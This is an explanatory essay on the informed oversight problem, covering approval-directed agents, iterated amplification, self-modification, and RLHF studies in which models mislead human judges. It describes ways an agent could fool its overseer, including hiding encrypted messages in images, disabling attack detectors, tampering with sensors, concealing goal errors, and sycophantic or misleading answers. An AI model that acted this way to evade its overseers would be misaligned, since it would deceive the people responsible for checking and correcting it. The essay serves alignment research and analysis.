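# The informed oversight problem and why self-modifying agents need strong guarantees about their overseers

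## An agent that is paid by its overseer's score

The informed oversight problem is an open problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to build AI systems that do what their users want. It arises when engineers train a system by having an overseer grade its work. Even a well-meaning overseer who is more capable than the system can give bad work a good grade, because the system may learn something about the work while producing it that the overseer never learns. Paul Christiano, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, posed the problem in 2016. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes it as one of eight topics. Christiano's *AI alignment topics*, a list of work he wanted to fund, describes the problem as how to train an AI to act and also "to provide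 information that will help an overseer evaluate it".

The problem is hardest when the overseer is reviewing a change to the agent itself or a design for its successor.

### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by reward. Suppose a company wants a model, the *agent*, to summarise long reports. An *overseer*, either a person or another system, reads each summary and gives it a score between 0 and 1. If one summary scores 0.8 and another 0.3, training software adjusts the agent's numerical weights to make summaries like the first slightly more likely and summaries like the second less likely. After many rounds, the agent writes summaries that score well.

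The score is the agent's reward. Being "paid" this reward means only that the agent's weights are adjusted according to the score, although people in the field often talk as if the agent worked for it the way an employee works for pay.

The company cares about the summary's *true value*, meaning how good it really is for the user, but the software trains the agent using only the overseer's score. If the overseer has no time to read the original report, a summary with an invented but plausible statistic may score better than one that honestly leaves a gap, and training then makes invention more likely. This can happen even if nobody designed the agent to cheat.

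Replacing the overseer with a program does not remove the difficulty. Taylor and colleagues consider a system that learns to play video games with the game's points as its reward. If it finds a glitch that yields very high scores, it switches to exploiting the glitch and ignores the parts of the game that the programmers had in mind. They point out that this problem can be worse in a more capable system, since it is better at finding loopholes.

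For many tasks, no program can score the agent's work. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where a training signal could come from. A program can tell who won a game of Go, and a person can judge whether a car is driving well, but neither a program nor an unaided person can reliably judge a proposed transit system or economic policy. An agent could be trained on growth figures that arrive several years later, but it would learn very slowly. Engineers therefore use something they can measure immediately, such as reported user satisfaction. The paper warns that an agent trained hard on that measure may maintain "fraudulent appearances" or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

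### Rating the action before its results come in

Christiano suggested having the overseer rate the action itself. An *approval-directed agent* estimates the rating the overseer would give each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer bases the rating on the results they expect, so nobody has to wait for the actual results. A simple precedent is TAMER, a 2009 framework in which a learner pursues the short-term approval of a human trainer.

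A *goal-directed* agent, by contrast, picks whatever action it expects to achieve its goal, even if no one else can see why the action works. In chess, it plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed agent plays the move its overseer would think best, which will sometimes be weaker.

The main reason to accept weaker moves is what happens when somebody makes a mistake in the set-up. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has an incentive to conceal the error, as Taylor and colleagues note, because its programmers would repair the goal if they found out. If an approval-directed agent has a bored overseer who barely glances at its proposals, Christiano expects the agent to be careless and people to notice soon. This seems right for a lazy overseer. It is less reassuring if the overseer makes consistent errors of judgment, because an agent that searches through many possible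 actions for the highest rating will tend to choose actions the overseer overrates.

The overseer's ratings also have to reflect the stakes. In Christiano's example, an agent must decide whether to drive across a bridge or take a detour. The agent puts the chance of a collapse at 1 percent and believes that the overseer knows for certain whether the bridge is sound. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour has 0.01, so the agent drives across. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, the expected rating of crossing is still 0.99, but the detour now has a higher rating, so the agent takes it.

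In the bridge case, the overseer knows something that the agent does not, and a sensible rating scale is enough to solve the problem. Informed oversight concerns the opposite case, in which the agent knows something relevant about its own action that the overseer doesn't know when rating it.

An approval-directed agent acts only on what looks good to both itself and its overseer, so the less capable of the two also limits what the agent can do. If the overseer is an ordinary person, the agent cannot get far beyond what that person could recognise as a good idea. A very capable agent of this kind therefore needs a very capable overseer.

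### Where a smarter overseer comes from

Christiano planned to build the overseer in stages, using the agents from earlier stages. An early version of the plan was called ALBA. The notes to his code repository *alba* describe it as a candidate scheme for training an aligned reinforcement learner, but also as theoretical and as having "a number of deal-breaking problems". By 2018 the idea had become *iterated amplification*.

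A person first trains a weak model to handle small tasks roughly as the person would. The model is no wiser than its trainer, but it runs fast, and the person can run many copies of it. The person then takes on a harder task, splits it into pieces, gives the pieces to copies of the model and combines the answers. This step is called *amplification*, because the team should do better than either the person or a single copy. The team is also slow and expensive to run, so engineers train a new model to do the same work quickly, a step called *distillation*. Copies of the new model then replace the old ones in the team, and the cycle starts again with a stronger overseer.

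One of the five toy problems that Christiano and colleagues used shows how the stages build on each other. A table maps each of 64 numbers to one of the same 64, with no two going to the same place, and the problem is to find where a given number ends up after 64 steps through the table. Suppose the overseer can look up only a single step. A natural way to split the question is to ask where the number is at the halfway point, then ask the same thing again starting from there. Once the model has learned one-step answers, the overseer can get two-step answers by asking it twice. The model then learns to give two-step answers directly, which lets the overseer get four-step answers, and after six doublings they reach 64 steps.

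In its own account of the same experiments, OpenAI gives the example of joining two paths through a network of points to make a longer path, and says that the experiments used no human. A hand-written program took the person's place and split a limited number of questions into parts. A second model learned to imitate those splits, then did the splitting that produced the agent's training data. The results are therefore evidence that the cycle can work on problems that divide cleanly into parts, but the paper says they don't show whether people can break up interesting real-world work in the same way.

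This plan is why Christiano could assume an overseer smarter than the agent. At every stage the overseer is the person plus several copies of the current model, so the model in training is always catching up with a team that includes copies of itself. The assumption holds as long as several copies working together do better than one, and whether they continue to do so depends on the limits of amplification.

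Whether informed oversight matters to the plan depends on how the model is trained in the distillation step. In the 2018 experiments, the model learned by copying the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would instead require engineers to learn a reward function from the team's judgments and train the model to maximise that reward. A model that copies mostly produces the kind of answer the team would have given, but a model that learns from the team's scores may find an answer that nobody on the team would have written. The team then has to judge the answer without having seen how it was produced, like the overseer who had the summary but no time to read the report, although the team is a more capable overseer. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a short encyclopedia entry, therefore treats the problem as a serious obstacle to approval-directed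 agents and to other approaches that use reinforcement learning.

### When the output is a change to the agent

The outputs so far have been summaries, chess moves and a drive across a bridge, but an agent's output can also be a change to the agent itself. Traditional models of rational action omit this possibility because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems with that assumption and treats the agent as a physical system within the world, made of parts. An agent that can act on the physical world can in principle act on those parts too.

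Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) built a formal model of this in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. Each action in the model has two parts: what the agent does to the world, and which *policy* it will follow at the next step. A policy is a rule that takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns its next action. An agent that always selects its current policy leaves itself unchanged. In another version of the model, the second part of the action instead selects the agent's next utility function, the measure by which it ranks outcomes, and this changes how the agent behaves.

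The most deliberate example in that paper is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is beneficial. A humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code also counts, as does a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its own computer. The definition therefore does not require the agent to intend the change. In the paper's example of a changed utility function, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent enter a command that permanently sets its measure of success to the maximum, after which it has no reason to play good chess.

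Rewriting code is the classic case of self-modification, and working systems already do a version of it. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) cites programs that repeatedly edit their own code and tools and improve their benchmark scores, without having to prove anything about an edit beforehand. An agent could also choose which data to train on and when, or help to build its *successor*, the agent that exists after the change. A model that builds a separate successor may leave its own weights unchanged, but a different agent acts next. The plan in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* relies heavily on changes like these. The first AIs to which people hand over important decisions would work on improving their own alignment and wisdom, and on making later handovers go well, so they would not have to be perfect at the start.

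*Gradient descent*, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network's weights, changes the agent, but researchers disagree about whether such ordinary training counts as self-modification. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* uses the term broadly and finds "constrained forms of self-modification" across contemporary machine learning, for instance in automated searches for better network designs. Everitt and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes standard learning programs such as Q-learning. Such a program's behaviour in a given situation changes with experience, but they count it as following a single policy throughout, because the policy takes in the whole history and so already includes the learning. Others distinguish cases by who decides on the training. On this view, developers who run gradient descent on data they picked have modified the agent, while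 an agent that has learned to decide when to run gradient descent on itself, and on what data, has modified itself.

For questions of oversight, it is probably most useful to distinguish self-modification from ordinary training by who decides on the change, since an overseer can only score what the agent puts forward. The overseer can approve or reject an agent's proposal to train on certain documents, or its draft of a new version of its own code, but a training step that runs on the developers' schedule gives the overseer no proposal to judge. Christiano's plan is close to a borderline case, because copies of one model help produce the scores or answers that shape the next, although a person directs the work.

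In that plan, a smarter party grades a weaker one at every stage. Two questions remain open. The first is whether the weaker party's output can still fool the smarter one. The second is what happens if the smarter party mistakenly approves a new agent, which will then act and may propose further changes of its own.

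## What the problem asks, and why a smarter overseer can still miss something

In his 2016 post *The informed oversight problem*, Christiano reduced the situation to one decision. An agent A takes an input x and produces an output y = A(x). An overseer B sees both and gives the output a score B(x, y) between 0 and 1. The output's true value is U(x, y). The problem is to design the reward or training so that A maximizes U as well as it can.

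The last phrase allows for weak agents, so a mediocre summary does not count as a failure here if it is the best the agent can do. The agent fails if it could have produced something better but learned to produce something worse because the worse output scored higher.

Christiano assumes that B is smarter than A and wants U to be high, but can only estimate U. A solution may change how B determines the score, what B sees, what A must provide along with y, or how the training uses the score. It should not depend on A failing to notice a way to cheat. Taylor and colleagues call solutions that do unsatisfactory in the long term, because they want methods that still work on far more capable systems.

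### Why the score should be enough

There is a short argument that a smarter overseer solves the problem simply by scoring honestly. Suppose that A cannot predict any error in B's score. For every output y that it might produce, A expects the score to equal the true value:

E[B(x, y)] = E[U(x, y)],

where E stands for the average over everything that A considers possible, given all it knows. B's score is then an *efficient estimate* of U relative to A. The two sides are equal for each y, so the output with the highest expected score is also the output with the highest expected true value. As Arbital puts it, maximizing the score is then equivalent to maximizing U from A's perspective.

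B can be wrong, even often, and the argument still holds as long as A cannot predict the direction of the error. An error of the same size on every output also does no harm, because it does not change how the outputs rank. Errors are dangerous only when A can predict them and they favour some outputs over others.

If the overseer B is smarter than A, it seems that A shouldn't be able to predict when B will overrate an output. To predict this, A must rely on some fact or reasoning. A smarter B should have the same fact and be capable of the same reasoning, so it should already have corrected the score. This argument comes from an earlier post by Christiano on adequate oversight.

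The argument fails because B may not have had every thought that A has had. B is smarter, so it could work out whatever A can, but it may never have tried. While choosing y, A does a particular computation and learns *logical facts*, which follow from information already available but which nobody knows until they do the computation. B receives only y and may have no way to guess which computation is worth repeating.

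### The plagiarised novel

Christiano first illustrated the problem with an agent that should create original art and an overseer who cannot tell original work from plagiarism. Taylor and colleagues use the example of a system that writes novels after training on a large collection of human ones. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the person grading it, it can take an existing novel and apply a simple rewriting scheme so that a text search finds no match. A person comparing the two books side by side would easily see the resemblance.

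An overseer can score honestly and still reward copying, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent can write a clumsy novel of its own, worth 0.5, or reword an obscure but excellent one. The excellent book would be worth 0.9 if it were original, but as a copy it is worth 0. The overseer knows from experience that one in ten manuscripts this polished is a copy, so it gives the book 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. That score is right on average across all such manuscripts, but the agent knows this one is a copy and can predict that the score will be 0.81 too high. Copying therefore scores higher than honest work, and training makes it more likely.

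The overseer can become more suspicious as copies become more common. Once it believes that more than four in nine polished manuscripts are copies, it scores every polished manuscript below 0.5, and the agent no longer gains by copying. But polished originals get the same low score, so an agent that had learned to write well would score higher by writing clumsily.

The overseer in this example may well own the source book, and may even have supplied it as training data, but it does not know which of perhaps millions of books to compare with the manuscript. The agent knows because it started from that book. A team of many copies of an earlier model has the same problem as a single reader unless one of the copies happens to make the right comparison.

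More feedback of the same kind doesn't help either, since a hundred readers who have never seen the source would all make the same mistake. Taylor and colleagues draw roughly this distinction between informed oversight and *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising a system when human feedback is expensive. Informed oversight can be hard even when feedback is cheap, because the system is complex and possibly deceptive.

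### Defending a computer

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, told Christiano that he had never understood why the problem was important, because he didn't see why anyone needed an AI to create original art. In a later post on informed oversight, Christiano had used a higher-stakes example, an agent that defends a computer system against attackers.

The user wants protection and gives the agent a high reward whenever no attack appears to have taken place. The agent therefore searches for actions that it expects will lead the user to conclude there was no attack. It could repel the attackers, or it could undermine whatever would have alerted the user. Christiano added that the same argument applies to an agent meant to acquire resources for its user, because it could instead convince the user that the resources are there.

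The overseer needs to understand what the agent understands about its own actions, and watching every action doesn't guarantee that. A person who sees every bit that crosses a network interface learns almost nothing, because a harmless sequence and a disastrous one can look alike. Christiano did not think the overseer had to fully understand how the agent works. It has to know which facts the agent knows, which is a narrower demand but still a difficult one.

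In the novel example, the agent learned the crucial fact while producing the output, but the defending agent may have learned what it knows during training. Gradient descent over many examples rewards successful reasoning about the world, and so stores regularities in the agent's weights. Dai guessed that the overseer was at a disadvantage because it judged each action from a fixed state of knowledge, and suggested giving it access to the past training data. Christiano agreed that the overseer could look at the data, and thought this was a reason the problem might be solvable. But he saw no guarantee that the overseer's explicit procedure would extract from the data everything that gradient descent had put into the agent.

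The agent also doesn't have to be plotting against anyone. In another discussion, Dai described an agent whose reasoning about something unrelated to its overseer happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation. Training then strengthens that reasoning because it scores well. An overseer looking for hostile intent in the agent would find none, because the search for the flaw takes place in the training process.

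### Rejecting what the overseer does not understand

Dai's main objection was that the overseer has an easy defence. If the agent proposes an action and the overseer cannot see the rationale for it, the overseer can give it a low score. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but Christiano's plan produces a stronger overseer at every stage, so the loss should be temporary. (Dai also proposed that the agent explain its rationale, an idea with difficulties of its own.)

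Christiano first replied that an overseer that approves only what it understands would have to reject actions that reliably lead to good results when discovering why they work is very hard. He found it plausible that much intelligent human behaviour rests on regularities of this sort. By the time amplification has produced an overseer that understands a given action, the agent will be more capable too, and there will be further actions that work for even more obscure reasons. In an interview he gave the example of an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an inscrutable argument about physics. People can approve the design and see what happens, or they can refuse, but if they always refuse, they permanently give up a large range of things that the AI could do. Their system would then not be *competitive*, meaning that it would be much less capable, or much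 more expensive, than one trained by somebody else without the restriction.

Dai answered that the overseer does not need to know the reason, because it could see that the action works and approve it on those grounds. Christiano thought this brought back the original problem, because the agent may know that the results only look good. The computer example supports his point, since a disabled detector would also produce a record of a hundred days without a detected attack.

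He also doubted that "accept only actions that we understand" was a clear rule. Any action has many consequences that the overseer foresees and many that it does not, and nobody can rule out the unforeseen ones. I think this is the more serious of his two replies, because it holds even for developers who are willing to accept a weaker system. A penalty for puzzling outputs works only on bad outputs that puzzle the overseer, and the reworded novel does not.

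Dai then suggested that the overseer instead ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself. The overseer would sometimes approve actions with bad consequences it had failed to foresee, but it would make those mistakes when acting alone too. Christiano replied that an overseer who makes a sophisticated decision for itself understands why the decision should work, unless the decision turns out well by luck or comes from a really powerful search. He considered powerful searches frightening for the same reason.

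Christiano and Dai then moved closer but did not fully agree. Christiano granted that an overseer must sometimes expect an action to go well just because similar actions have gone well before. He thought this kind of reasoning was too important to leave out, and he accepted that it creates the danger even when the overseer rates actions before seeing their results. Dai pointed out that a person working alone runs the same risk. Someone with an imperfect attack detector might try many defences and keep using one that happens to fool the detector. Dai is right that people can deceive themselves without any agent's help, but training on an overseer's score makes the problem worse because it repeats the search thousands of times and reinforces whatever it finds.

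### Whether another way of training would avoid it

If rewarding the agent for high scores causes the trouble, engineers could stop doing it. Dai asked why Christiano's plan needed reinforcement learning, when the amplified overseer could demonstrate good answers and the new model could learn to copy them. Christiano did not see how a system trained only to copy could be competitive, unless reinforcement learning turned out to add nothing. Another participant suggested that finding an action the overseer approves of may take much less computation than imitating the overseer.

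Copying would also leave part of the problem unsolved. A model can do well on its training examples while pursuing an aim its trainers never intended. One participant imagined an agent that searches for plans serving a malicious goal, keeps those that would look good to the overseer, and submits one with an ordinary explanation. Dai objected that further training should favour a similar agent that cares slightly more about looking good and slightly less about its malicious goal, until the goal disappeared. The reply was that reinforcement learning is not guaranteed to find the best possible agent and may settle on a worse one.

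Engineers could look for such a model using *adversarial training*, in which they search for inputs that make it behave unacceptably and then train it not to. But they have to recognise unacceptable behaviour, including behaviour that is bad for reasons only the model knows. Christiano therefore described informed oversight as a prerequisite for both rewarding good behaviour and training away bad behaviour, which is why it may be unavoidable. By the end of 2016 he no longer ranked it as the most serious problem, but in the later exchange with Dai he still thought amplification would not be a good training scheme without a solution to it.

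### Experiments with human judges

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) is the standard way to train language models on people's approval. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict human ratings, and use its predictions to score the language model's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tests whether this makes a model more correct or only more convincing.

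They used two tasks whose right answers they could establish independently. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. The models were small, with about 7 billion weights each. For the first task, the judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For the second, they were 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges did not know whether an output came from a model before or after RLHF.

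For the reading task, the researchers tried one reward model trained on judgments of that task and another trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train one. Judges in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the official set.

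| Training reward | Rise in judges' approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. On programs, the judges spent slightly longer after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier, but the outputs had changed. The reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently, where the earlier version had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test a judge wrote but failed most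 of the official ones. When the researchers trained a model on true correctness instead, it misled the judges far less often.

The experiment resembles a small version of the informed oversight problem, because the judges were almost certainly more capable than the models they were judging, but it has serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training software had cut the passages so short that in about 86 to 88 percent of cases the model could not have determined the right answer. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to sound right but has no way to learn which answer is correct. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with roughly a third of the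 problem descriptions cut off.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They used a newer language model, had it reason step by step, and gave both it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. In the original set-up, it had gone from about 52 to about 50. When they cut the story again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and they no longer saw it fall as the reward rose. They did not rerun the human study, and they tested only one of the three set-ups. The original researchers told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because real raters often cannot check a long text either. The 2024 paper had not mentioned this choice.

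The corrected run fits the efficient-estimate argument fairly well. A reward model that has never seen the story makes errors that an agent can exploit with a persuasive argument. When the reward model and the agent both had the story, training for a high score also raised accuracy. But both received it at once, so we cannot tell from this run how much of the gain came from informing the overseer. The 2024 figures are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the incentive to mislead, and they note that systems trained on feedback from their own users have already shown the effect.

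The best-known case in a released product dates from April 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which preference data make the reward favour sycophancy and the model more sycophantic. Flattery is a simpler failure than plagiarism because the user can see everything that is wrong with the reply, but people sometimes reward it anyway.

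*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to the case of an overseer who lacks a fact. After RLHF, more than 80 percent of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48 percent increase. But its responses in a marketplace test also became more misleading, with more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (using true statements to create a false impression). The increases were smaller on a test of political neutrality, ranging from about 4 percent for paltering and unverified claims to nearly 10 percent for weasel words. A rater who sees only the response is unlikely to notice when it leaves out something important.

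If people train AI systems to do safety research, the same weakness could affect the research that is supposed to fix it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that a system trained on systematically flawed human supervision will make the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers miss. Because these mistakes would remain after human review, alignment research done by AI could then contain more errors than equivalent research done by people. This prediction is based on how such systems learn and does not depend on the system wanting to deceive anybody.

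In *Looks Fine to Me*, a controlled study from October 2026, 36 participants completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. The study did not train the agent on participants' approval, so it measures only how easily people overlook such errors. But the participants who ran the wrong checks were in much the same position as the reader of the copied novel, who could have confirmed the plagiarism in minutes but did not know which book to compare it with.

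## Small cases where checking is harder than producing

In the plagiarised novel example, nobody can say exactly how much work it would take to find the source book, or how much the agent knows about what it copied. Arbital has four artificial tasks that are easier to specify, and Christiano's 2016 post has a fifth in which one can count every step.

### Answers that the agent can prove

To solve a Sudoku, a person fills the empty squares of a grid so that no number repeats in any row, column or marked box. In Arbital's version, the agent solves the whole puzzle but hands over only part of its solution. The answer is good if somebody could fill in the remaining squares without breaking the rules.

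The example needs a puzzle with many solutions. If there were only one, as in newspaper puzzles, an overseer could solve the puzzle and compare. With many, a smarter overseer can find some solutions, but most will disagree with the agent's squares, and that doesn't show the squares are wrong. The overseer could also start from the agent's squares and try to complete the grid. A computer can do that almost instantly on a nine-by-nine grid, so the example also needs a far larger grid, where the overseer would have to solve a hard new puzzle for every answer it grades.

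The second task uses a *one-way function* f. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. SHA-256, a common example, turns an input of any length into 256 bits (zeros and ones). The agent must produce a string y that equals f(111x) for some string x, where 111x is x with three ones in front. The agent picks an x and computes f(111x) once. The overseer sees 256 random-looking bits, and being smarter doesn't help it work back to x.

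The task makes sense only if x is short, a condition that Arbital leaves out here. If x could have any length, nearly every 256-bit string would equal f(111x) for some x, so nearly every answer would be right. If x has 100 bits, at most 2^100 of the 2^256 possible strings are right answers. An agent that flips 256 coins is then almost certain to be wrong, but its answer looks just like a right one.

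The overseer can easily fix the problem in both tasks by giving a score of zero to any answer that comes without a proof. For the Sudoku the proof is the completed grid, and for the string it is x. The agent already has the proof because it used it to produce the answer. The overseer can check it by reading through the grid or computing f once. The score then matches the true value, so the agent cannot predict any error in it.

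### Answers that only the agent could discredit

In the reverse of the string task, y is good only if it does *not* equal f(111x) for any short x. The agent should choose y by flipping 256 coins. If x is 100 bits long, the chance that this produces a bad string is at most one in 2^156. But the agent can also easily produce a bad string on purpose by picking an x and computing f(111x). To rule this out, the overseer would have to try all 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) values of x.

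An agent that cheated could prove it by revealing x, but one that flipped coins has nothing comparable to reveal. Saying that it flipped coins isn't proof, because a cheating agent could say the same.

Arbital's fourth task involves *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. A computer typically stores each pixel of a colour picture as three numbers from 0 to 255, and nobody can see the difference when one of them changes by 1. The lowest bit of each number can therefore carry hidden data, and a picture with a million pixels could hold about 375,000 characters of text this way, enough for a short novel.

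In the version that Taylor and colleagues give, system A makes pictures of cats, and system B has to ensure that A is not using those bits to send messages to system C. If A works as intended, the bits are uniformly random. A and B both know C's public key, which can be used to encrypt messages to C, but neither has the private key needed to read them. A can encrypt a message so that it looks like random bits and put it in the picture. B has no effective way to tell this picture from a clean one, even if B is more intelligent than A. More generally, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proved that if one-way functions exist, there are secure methods of steganography, in which an eavesdropper cannot tell that anyone is sending a message.

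B therefore has to give all cat pictures the same score. If the score is high, B rewards pictures with hidden messages, and if it is low, B fails to reward clean ones. A could prove that its picture contains a hidden message by giving B the message and the random numbers used to encrypt it, since B could then repeat the encryption and compare the bits. A has no such evidence to show that a picture is clean.

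| Task | Short proof that the output is good | Short proof that the output is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Sudoku | The completed grid | None in general |
| String that must equal f(111x) | x | None known |
| String that must not equal f(111x) | None known | x |
| Picture without a hidden message | None known | The message and the random numbers used to encrypt it |

Demanding a proof works for the Sudoku because an agent that solved the puzzle can always supply one. Neither an honest agent nor a cheating one can prove that a picture is clean, so demanding proof would punish both. The overseer needs the cheating agent to confess, but confessing would only lower its score.

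The overseer could reward the agent for revealing damaging information. *AI safety via market making* describes an old proposal of this kind by Katja Grace, "How to buy a truth from a liar", which rewards the liar whenever its information changes the listener's mind. But the agent here also chooses the output, so an extra reward for revealing things would give it a reason to choose outputs about which there is a lot to reveal.

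Another possible fix is to make the agent generate its output in a provably random way. For example, the agent could commit to a string before the overseer flips 256 coins, and the two could then combine their strings so that neither controls the result. With the cat pictures, B could overwrite the lowest-order bits with random ones before passing the picture on. Arbital doubts that this approach extends much beyond such cases. It works because a good output here is random, which is not true of a good novel or a good plan for defending a computer. Even with the pictures, a message coded in the cat's pose would survive the overwriting.

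Most real outputs have arguments for and against them. A programmer reviewing code may see that it passes twenty tests, while the agent that wrote it also knows of an input that makes it fail. An agent rewarded for a high score has a reason to mention the tests but not the input.

### Counting the steps with an oracle

In the string and picture tasks, cheating takes about as little effort as honest work. If the scores are also equal, nothing in training particularly favours either. In Christiano's model, honest work takes more effort, which tends to make training favour cheating.

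The model has an *oracle*, O. Anyone can give O a string of 100 bits and get back another string of 100 bits, but the only way to learn what O returns for a given string is to *query* it. Each query represents a piece of computation, and the answer represents a logical fact.

The agent receives a 10-bit string x, say 1011001110, and must produce a 100-bit string y such that O(y) begins with x. The honest method is to query O on different strings until one works. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible 10-bit beginnings, so if O is otherwise random, the search takes about 1,024 queries on average.

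The agent can also take a shortcut by picking any 80-bit string z, appending x twice to make the 100-bit string zxx, and querying O on it. Christiano sets up O so that if the agent submits the result as its y, O(y) is certain to begin with x. This takes one query, but he also stipulates that any output of the form O(zxx) is worthless, like the copied novel.

The overseer can confirm with a single query that O(y) begins with x, but honest and worthless outputs both pass that test. To find out whether the agent took the shortcut, the overseer has to look for a z such that O(zxx) equals y. There are 2^80 candidates (about 1.2 × 10^24), and trying them all at a billion queries a second would take about 38 million years. An overseer that made a million times as many queries as the honest search needs would still have less than one chance in a quadrillion of finding the right z.

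| Task | Queries |
|---|---|
| Finding an honest output | About 1,024 on average |
| Producing a worthless output that passes | 1 |
| Detecting the shortcut from y alone | Up to 2^80 |
| Detecting the shortcut with the agent's queries in view | 1 |

Suppose the agent may make only 100 queries. An honest search then succeeds about 9 percent of the time, while the shortcut always produces a passing output. If the overseer gives 1 to every output that passes and 0 to the rest, honest work scores 0.09 on average and cheating scores 1. A more careful overseer might give a passing output 0.999, because only about one in a thousand passing strings is worthless. Like the score for the polished manuscript, this is right on average across all passing strings, but an agent that took the shortcut knows its own string is worthless.

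An agent that cheated can prove it by revealing z, but an honest agent has no short proof that it didn't cheat. It could list the strings it tried before finding one that worked. A cheating agent could fake this list, though, by writing down a couple of hundred random strings without querying them, because they would most likely all have failed.

The overseer therefore needs a query record that the agent cannot edit. In that record, zxx stands out because it ends with x written twice, and one query confirms that O returns y for it. The overseer's intelligence barely affected its chances, but the record reduces the work from up to 2^80 queries to one. In real systems, the equivalent would be inspecting the agent's computation. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders instead applies random checks with large penalties to the same model.

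### How far the small cases carry over

The record is the least realistic part of the oracle model. A neural network carries out long chains of arithmetic rather than sending separate queries to an oracle, so there may be no single line in a log that corresponds to the thought "this is a copy of that book". A record of how the agent produced one output would also omit whatever the agent learned during training.

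The overseer in the model knows exactly what cheating looks like, so it can search for a string that ends in xx. Real overseers lack this advantage, even with a perfect record. Someone reviewing a plan for a computer's defences may have no such description of what would make the plan bad.

In another respect the model is too pessimistic, because its oracle is random apart from the shortcut, so the overseer can only try one z after another. Real subjects have more structure. A reader who suspects plagiarism can start with books of the same period and style instead of searching a library in random order. The figure of 2^80 shows that the gap between producing and checking can be enormous, but it isn't an estimate of the gap for novels or software.

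Christiano called the cat-picture steganography case implausible in itself, and Taylor and colleagues consider it somewhat less plausible than plagiarism. They use it because it makes the difficulty especially clear. They care more about the general pattern that a system can depart from its intended behaviour in many ways that are hard to detect, at least some of them harmful.

Saunders also sketched a version with neural networks in *Proposal for an Implementable Toy Model of Informed Oversight*. The agent produces a representation and trains a network to extract information from it. The overseer gets a copy of that network with random noise added, and the agent chooses how much noise. By running the copy, the overseer can estimate how much the agent is deceiving it. Saunders expected the informed oversight problem to appear in this set-up. That would be useful because the agent has to learn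 how to hide information, whereas in the oracle model it already has a method.

All these cases assume that a cheating agent knows it has cheated. Christiano later used the Fermat test for prime numbers to consider a case where it might not. To test a number n, one picks another number a and checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Every prime passes, and most other numbers fail for some choice of a. But 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17, passes for every prime a, as *Primes — Probably* points out. Such numbers, called Carmichael numbers, pass because of a coincidence. Subtracting 1 from each factor of 561 gives 2, 10 and 16, and all three divide 560.

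Suppose someone asks an agent for a large prime with another property that is rare among primes but common among other numbers. If the agent knows only the Fermat test, it may try candidates until one passes and return a Carmichael number. An overseer who read the agent's complete record would find an honest search and a passed test. The agent has no proof that the number is composite, so telling the overseer everything the agent knows would not help.

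Mathematicians have solved this difficulty for primes by finding better tests. Christiano was concerned about an AI that picks actions because it predicts the sensors will show good results, when its method of prediction cannot distinguish good results from tampered sensors. He called this an extremely weird situation. In every case he knew of where a function gives the same answer for two clearly different reasons, there was a known efficient way to tell the reasons apart. Still, he put only about a 20 percent chance on a general theorem to this effect being true and strong enough to rule out the tampering.

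## Why approving a self-modification calls for a stronger guarantee

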